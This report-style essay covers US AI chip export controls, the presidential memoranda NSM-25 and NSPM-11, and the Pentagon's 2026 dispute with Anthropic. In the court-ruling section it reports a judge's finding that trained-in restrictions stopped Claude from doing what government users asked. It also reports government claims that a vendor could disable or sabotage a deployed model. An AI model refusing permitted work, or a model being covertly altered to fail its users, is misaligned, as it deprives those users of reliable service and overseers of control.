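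Applicants had to meet several conditions:

- Exports would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Shipments to China would not exceed half of what the company had shipped of the same chip for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples of each shipment, inside the United States, to confirm what the chips could do.

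The testing requirement meant that chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on such chips the day before, which let the government collect its share without charging for the licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips lawfully and rent them to a firm in Beijing.

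The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this opening twice in 2026. On 31 May it issued guidance that chips for companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies still needed a licence anywhere in the world (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), that requirement dated from 2023, but BIS had moved it into the section of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule rewrote, so the promise not to enforce that rule left the requirement's status unclear. Data centres that already had such chips without a licence could keep using them for the time being.

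A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply companies from China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, enough to train a model like GPT-4 in about two years. As Morrison Foerster explain, the limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, so the rule appears to let a Chinese company rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for most sales to American companies there. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion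 in these countries.

The administration was divided over chip sales, and the announcement came in the week of Trump's planned visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual in an agency's release about its own regulation.

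Ten days earlier the government had held back another control. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that rule for a year under a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027.

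Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it in December. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to rented computing power, and a House committee approved a bill to let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales. On 4 December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed the Remote Access Security Act as pending legislation, along with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their limits on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

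### How nuclear suppliers do it

Nuclear exporters coordinate through two supplier regimes, which are agreements among exporting states on what they will sell, to whom and on what conditions. The older one, the Zangger Committee, has 39 members and grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. It does not define the equipment, so a group of exporters led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger began working out a definition in 1971 and published it in 1974. The definition became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

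In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven nuclear exporters, including France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 member governments, including China and Russia, and adopts its guidelines by consensus. Each government still issues its own export licences, and international law does not require it to follow the guidelines. In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme partly with ordinary industrial machinery, the group added a list of such dual-use goods. Its members also agreed to supply the nuclear items on its trigger list only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on the imports.

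A country that accepts IAEA safeguards can buy a reactor. It declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing, an amount the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Unlike nuclear agreements, the chip rules do not offer access in exchange for inspections, so a Chinese company cannot get Nvidia's newest chips by letting inspectors into its data centre. The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule establishes what a chip can do before it leaves the United States, while nuclear inspectors check what the buyer is doing with the material years later. Officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security do visit some foreign buyers, but there are few such officials, and the government otherwise relies on sellers to check their customers.

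| | AI chips | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom, 1949 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government | Each member, under guidelines that all 48 adopt by consensus | Each member, but any other could veto an exception |
| What is listed | Chips above a performance limit, fast memory, chipmaking equipment | Nuclear material and equipment, dual-use machinery | Arms, nuclear items, and industrial goods including computers |
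| Main target | China and Chinese-owned companies | Countries that refuse full safeguards | The Soviet bloc and China |
| Checks on use | Mostly by sellers and buyers | IAEA inspectors | Mostly national, with conditions on some computer sales |
| Payment for permission | 15% for the H20, 25% for the H200 | None | None |

Chip export controls differ most sharply from nuclear ones over payment. The government asked for a share of the revenue from H200 sales, but no nuclear supplier can offer money instead of safeguards. If a sale endangers national security, a share of the revenue does not make it safe. Until the president named a price, the government's default was to refuse exports of the H200. This weakens the possible defense that officials first judged the chip safe enough to sell and only then asked for a share.

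Politics has shaped nuclear export controls too. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under heavy American pressure, exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States needed every other member to agree to that exemption, whereas it could allow exports of the H20 and H200 chips without any other country's agreement.

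The United States needed other countries' help to stop China from making its own advanced chips, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron make machines that no American company could replace. The Dutch government had withheld a licence to export ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding that they never published. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from that July, and the Netherlands required them for some of ASML's next most advanced machines from September. Neither government named China in its rules. A year later the Dutch added two older models. The United States had considerable leverage, because it claims the right to control foreign goods made with American technology. It used that power over more chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but exempted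 Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

The United States partly passed the test of supply abroad in every year from 2022. The Diffusion Rule came closest to a full pass because it covered every country and some model weights, but it let allies buy chips almost freely and never took effect in practice.

### The Cold War embargo as a rival precedent

The chip controls resemble CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, more than nuclear export controls in several respects. The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 to deny the Soviet bloc goods of military value, and later applied it to China as well. It had no treaty, and had 17 members by the end. Its aim was to keep a named adversary some years behind, so it restricted sales because of who the buyer was, regardless of any promises or safeguards on how the goods would be used. American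 officials gave a similar reason for the chip rules in 2022, when they wrote of limiting China's military modernisation.

CoCom controlled computers by a formula for theoretical speed. American regulators repeatedly raised the limits in the 1990s because ordinary office machines kept reaching them. The 2022 chip rule still lists older computers by a later version of that measure, called adjusted peak performance. The limits for chips have also risen. The 2026 limit for case-by-case review is more than four times the 4,800 that BIS chose in 2022.

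Companies also violated the embargo. In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies in 1988, after the equipment had been in use for years.

The chip rules came about differently from CoCom's controls. CoCom's members argued over every list in Paris, and any one of them could veto an exception. BIS described its 2022 control as unilateral and said it would adopt a multilateral one if a regime agreed on it. Such an agreement was unlikely because CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia.

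### Smuggling and Chinese computing power

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

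The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm much smaller amounts. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

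Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate, based partly on public trade statistics, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but shipments to China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which only AI servers cost. The firm counts at least $11 billion of them in 2026. These shipments can't be licensed H200s, because BIS offered case-by-case review only for chips leaving from the United States.

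At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 to 1.1 million. The public statistics for 2026 support between a fifth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on data that the firm sells to subscribers. The firm believes the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, and it notes that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad.

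Even with smuggling, China seems to have had far less computing power than the United States. In a data set of about 500 AI supercomputers that Epoch AI compiled in 2025, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China about 15%. The data set covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's real share may have been larger. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year.

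These figures are the main evidence for the controls. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Supporters can also blame the disappointing results on gaps in the rules. BIS said it refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment, yet the A800 and H800 chips stayed legal to sell to China for about a year.

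Critics point out that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only months, a short lag given that China has perhaps a fifth of the computing power. This suggests that the controls delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. It doesn't show that the controls failed, since nobody knows how those developers would have done with unlimited chips, and a company can match a rival's model but have too few chips to serve as many customers.

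The other main objection is that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Castellano (2026), in the investment column *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they are giving Huawei and its rival Cambricon a market that subsidies could never have given them. A member of Congress passed on a similar warning from a constituent in comments on the 2022 rule. A protected market does help a new industry, but Huawei also needs factories, and Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips it can make. Washington also could not simply return the market to Nvidia, because when it allowed sales of the company's H20 chip again in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it.

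## Two presidential memoranda on AI and national security

The chip rules bind American companies only when they sell abroad. Joe Biden and Donald Trump also told federal agencies how to deal with the companies that build frontier models at home. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Such a memorandum is a presidential order that executive branch agencies must follow. It places no duties on private companies, and a president cannot use one to create a crime or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

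### What Biden ordered in 2024

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden acknowledged that recent advances in AI had come "mostly outside of Government", from companies that held much of the computing power and expertise. He wanted agencies to work quickly with those companies so that the country would not lose ground to its competitors. Brainard, his chief economic adviser, gave the same reason in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), where she called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security.

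Biden made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute responsible for testing models before release. Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or cause harm on their own. The tests were voluntary, and even the target of two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". If the institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it had no power to delay the release. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department was to test each model's knowledge of nuclear weapons within 30 days of receiving it.

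The memorandum draws on atomic law in its provisions for those nuclear tests. The Energy Department could use restricted data in the tests, and it had to advise the president every year on whether action was needed to stop models from disclosing such data. Restricted data are secret whoever produces them, so a chatbot that worked out part of a bomb design could in principle generate some on a company's own servers. Even then, the restricted data would be the information about the bomb. Biden did not extend the category to the model or to the company's training methods.

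He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities. He told White House staff to speed up permits for private data centres and the power lines that supply them, and the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities. He also declared it a national security priority to help foreign AI experts come to the United States and work there, whereas the 1946 Act would have required the FBI to investigate each of them first.

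The Biden White House judged that foreign states were "almost certainly" trying to obtain American AI, and it counted model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would save a rival most of the cost of building a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner also worried about the theft of weights, but Biden's measures were much milder than the government project Aschenbrenner had predicted. Biden told intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether an investor would gain access to weights or training methods. Companies could get government help "as necessary".

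The prohibitions applied to the government's own use of AI and did not restrict what developers could train or sell. A separate framework, published the same day, barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, maintain human oversight and list the use in a yearly inventory, though they could grant waivers.

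Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, with 88 days left in office. Apart from setting up two working groups, almost nothing it required was due before he left, and the first 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. On his first day, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, but he left NSM-25 itself formally in force for more than sixteen months.

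### What Trump ordered in 2026

Trump organised the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) around four "pillars", which he called adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Adoption means getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could bring in models from several vendors and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. In 1945 the government had a weapon the public did not know existed, whereas by 2026 its officials worried that ordinary customers had better AI than the armed forces did. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the passage as a tacit admission that classification and slow procurement had put the military behind.

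Under the second pillar, agencies are to adapt commercial or openly available models, and may build their own where security or mission needs rule those out. Congress had set the opposite default for atomic energy in 1946, making government production the rule.

The rule that drew the most attention, in the assurance pillar, says agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

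Read literally, the rule would require the government to keep its own copy of the weights on machines the vendor cannot reach, because a company that runs a model in its own data centre can always switch it off, even if a contract forbids it. This is as close as either memorandum comes to state ownership, since the weights are the most valuable thing a laboratory makes. But the government would hold only a licensed copy, as a customer, and the company could still sell the same model to everyone else.

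The fourth pillar bars security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against these policies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, agencies may terminate either for default, meaning the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency that still needs the company can grant a waiver of up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Trump set no deadline for ending the contracts, although Small Wars Journal lists this among the 90-day tasks. The penalty is loss of government business, so a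 company that can do without it can keep whatever limits it wants, whereas someone who defied the 1946 Act could go to prison.

Trump offered protection to companies on good terms with the government. Within 120 days, security agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" developers, share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, strengthen data centres and help vet staff. One stated concern was distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, the White House had described Chinese laboratories doing this with millions of queries. Companies could decline all of this help, including the vetting.

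### The deadlines

Trump set deadlines for eleven deliverables. Four were due after 90 days, on 3 September 2026: a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a computing plan that should include high-security sites and an AI testing range. The other seven, due on 3 October, covered the purchasing rules, the partnerships, shared data and models, a reserve of outside experts, a training curriculum, a security strategy and standard testing methods.

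It is unclear how many of these the agencies met. The autonomous weapons directive is the easiest to check because the Pentagon published the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In late July, about six weeks before the deadline, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged officials to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that picks targets. Several of the other products could exist without anyone outside government seeing them. The annex is secret, agencies will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", and Trump did not require them to publish the computing plan, which also depends on Congress for money.

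### What the critics objected to

The Trump administration was the harshest critic of NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum accused the old one of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single vendors. Biden's rules on discrimination and civil rights presumably prompted the first complaint, and they did add work. The text of NSM-25 gives little support to the second. Biden had ordered a working group to simplify purchasing so that inexperienced companies could compete and the government would have a wide range of systems to choose from, though agencies may have come to rely on one vendor anyway.

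Privacy advocates objected to losing the same rules. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complains that Trump removed Biden's list of banned and high-impact uses and put nothing comparable in its place. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law also protects noncitizens in the country. A memorandum can't cancel those legal protections, but an agency that reads only the memorandum may overlook them. The complaint about the missing framework may be premature, because the governance policy due in September was to follow, as far as appropriate, the rules for civilian agencies, which require safeguards for high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal makes the narrower objection, which is harder to answer, that Trump set up no oversight body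 or reporting duty for the bans on censorship and surveillance. He did require a written report whenever an agency keeps a disfavoured contractor.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", since both presidents made human commanders responsible for what AI does. He doubts that people will trust this White House to do what its memo says, and he asks what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, is more positive and praises the orders on talent, secure computing and testing.

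In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Michael Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" by the administration in two documents taken together: NSPM-11, which he dates to 6 June, and a 2 June executive order on testing models before release. The tone had changed since July 2025, when Trump's AI plan called for dismantling regulatory barriers. But the testing requirements that Klare quotes from the memorandum cover only systems that security agencies use, so they don't apply to a developer that sells only to the public.

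Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, gives the best explanation of why the two texts are so alike. He describes the United States as a large customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Officials who can't outbuild the laboratories have to use contracts and make several vendors compete. "Cannot replicate" may be too strong, because the government could afford a serious attempt if it spent the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The dependence is therefore partly a choice about money. Nguyen also notes that the rule against disabling systems settles who controls a model once the military has it, but not who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to write limits on use into law.

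### An order on the 1946 model

Both memoranda fail all six tests. The table's last column shows what a president who wanted the 1946 arrangements would have had to seek.

| Test | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) | On the 1946 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Companies keep their models and data centres | The same, but vendors may not be able to disable systems the military uses | The state takes title to weights and large clusters and pays compensation |
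| Secrecy by law | Companies publish what they choose | Companies publish what they choose | Training methods are secret from the moment someone thinks of them |
| Permission to build or release | Voluntary tests, with advice to the developer | Tests of systems the government uses | The state trains all frontier models and licenses their use |
| State clearance of staff | Easier entry for foreign experts | Help with vetting, for willing companies | The FBI investigates everyone with access |
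| Control of supply abroad | Closer review of foreign investors | Intelligence on foreign AI, shared with allies | A ban on exporting weights and methods |
| Public funding | Research computing and faster permits | Secure computing sites, if Congress pays | The state pays for frontier training |

No president could have enacted the measures in the last column without Congress, because ownership, licensing and new criminal penalties would all have needed a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Holding a memorandum to this standard may therefore seem unfair.

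A president can still begin a good deal on his own authority, as Roosevelt did with the bomb project. Biden or Trump could have told the Energy Department to train frontier models in its own laboratories, and told the Commerce Department to require licences before companies shared training methods with foreign employees. Biden's Commerce Department did cover some model weights in the Diffusion Rule less than three months after NSM-25, but he had not ordered this in the memorandum.

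A president could have asked Congress to legislate for the rest, as Truman did for atomic energy in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. Neither memorandum includes such a request for AI. Biden did tell agencies to consider whether they needed new legal powers, but these were powers to encourage investment in the industry.

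## Military contracts with AI companies

Trump's rule against vendors that can disable military AI came a few months after a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Such a dispute would have been very unlikely in the atomic programme because, although private companies did much of the work, the government owned the plants and everything they produced.

### How du Pont ran Hanford

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, persuaded the chemical company du Pont to build and operate the plutonium plant at Hanford. The Army acquired the land, paid for the reactors and owned them. Du Pont supplied the engineers, managers and operators, and the government reimbursed its costs. Officials call such a site "government-owned, contractor-operated".

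Du Pont's fee for its work on the atomic bomb was one dollar. In the 1930s senators had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, and its directors didn't want to face the same charge over a secret weapon. Government auditors later asked Du Pont to return about a third of the fee because the work had ended earlier than planned. Most other contractors made a profit. Tennessee Eastman, which ran an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, got its costs plus $22,500 a month and a further sum for each bank of machines.

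The government took the rights to inventions made at Hanford, and Army security officers investigated the staff. It also promised to cover du Pont's losses, since nobody could estimate what an accident at a plutonium plant might cost. Congress extended that kind of protection to the whole nuclear industry in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million in claims after an accident, on top of private insurance.

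Atomic contractors could stop working for the government. Du Pont handed Hanford over to General Electric in 1946, and Monsanto gave up the Oak Ridge laboratory soon afterwards, following disagreements with the Atomic Energy Commission. But the government kept the plants, and a company that left could not make plutonium for anyone else.

To copy this for AI, the Pentagon would have built its own data centres and hired OpenAI or Anthropic to train models in them, paying the company's costs plus a fee. The government would have owned the weights and any new training methods. If the company disliked the terms, it could have left, and another contractor would have taken over the same models right away.

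### The $200 million agreements

The Pentagon bought access to existing models. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and announced others with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's was a fixed-price "other transaction" for prototypes. Such agreements are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules and can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

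Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the maximum. It is unclear how much the Pentagon later spent under the four agreements. Spending the full $800 million would have amounted to about a ninth of Hanford's cost through the end of 1945, adjusted for inflation.

The next table compares the $200 million ceiling with what each company was earning at about that time. The comparison treats the full amount as one year's spending, which overstates the companies' dependence on the Pentagon, since Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

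| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion in 2024 | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, at the rate of June 2025 | 2% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion, at the rate of August 2025 | 4% |
| xAI | About $430 million, at the rate of the third quarter of 2025 | 47% |

Only xAI could have come to rely on the money, and it has since become part of SpaceX, which has large government contracts of its own. By February 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $14 billion, so the whole award equaled about five days of revenue.

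The Pentagon depended more on Anthropic than Anthropic did on the Pentagon. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees military technology, admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work.

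Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude in ways it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

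Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI could do things that lawmakers had not foreseen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. In January 2026 he had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

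It is doubtful that Anthropic really had a veto. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its written limits. Michael pointed to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that, but Anthropic was offering a way around its own prohibition, and Lin found no evidence that it had asked for any other role in military decisions.

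Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put government orders first. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

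At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time, though Amodei had repeatedly offered to. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

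### What OpenAI and xAI signed

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for such work earlier that month. OpenAI published extracts from its contract, which let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

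On paper, OpenAI's limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but OpenAI tied its weapons clause to the rules in force, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's deal on the day he lost his own, but his criticism was fair for the weapons clause. The Pentagon could change what OpenAI had agreed to by revising its directive on autonomous weapons, without any change to the contract.

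By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent. In October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The move had taken about seven months.

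### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two procurement laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that foreign spies could tamper with the Pentagon's computers through its suppliers. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

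Michael had written the justification the day before, in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

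Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order the boycott. By then the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running military system. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic can't access it or shut it down. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

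On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, so the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

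Katsas's technical argument is better than the one the government abandoned. A model on an isolated military computer can still refuse an order because of how its developer trained it, and tests before deployment won't catch every case. But in the example that government lawyers cited repeatedly before Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. The argument is a reason for the Pentagon to test every model carefully, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

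The judges applied different laws, so most of their conclusions are compatible, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the administration was retaliating against speech, whereas the appeals court found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the government considered essential. The timing gives the appeals court's finding some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February to get Anthropic to accept the term, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the dispute had been in the press for weeks, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also told Lin that the danger of a secretly altered model existed whatever the contract allowed, which would mean that signing would not have removed the risk.

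The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the appeal, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, which Lin explicitly said it could do, but it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for tasks such as payroll.

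Constantin (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude for military work. Anthropic can sell to other agencies and to private customers, including defence companies for their civilian business.

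### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban. Claude was then part of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built to help military staff analyse intelligence and choose targets. The phase-out period allowed the armed forces to keep using Claude.

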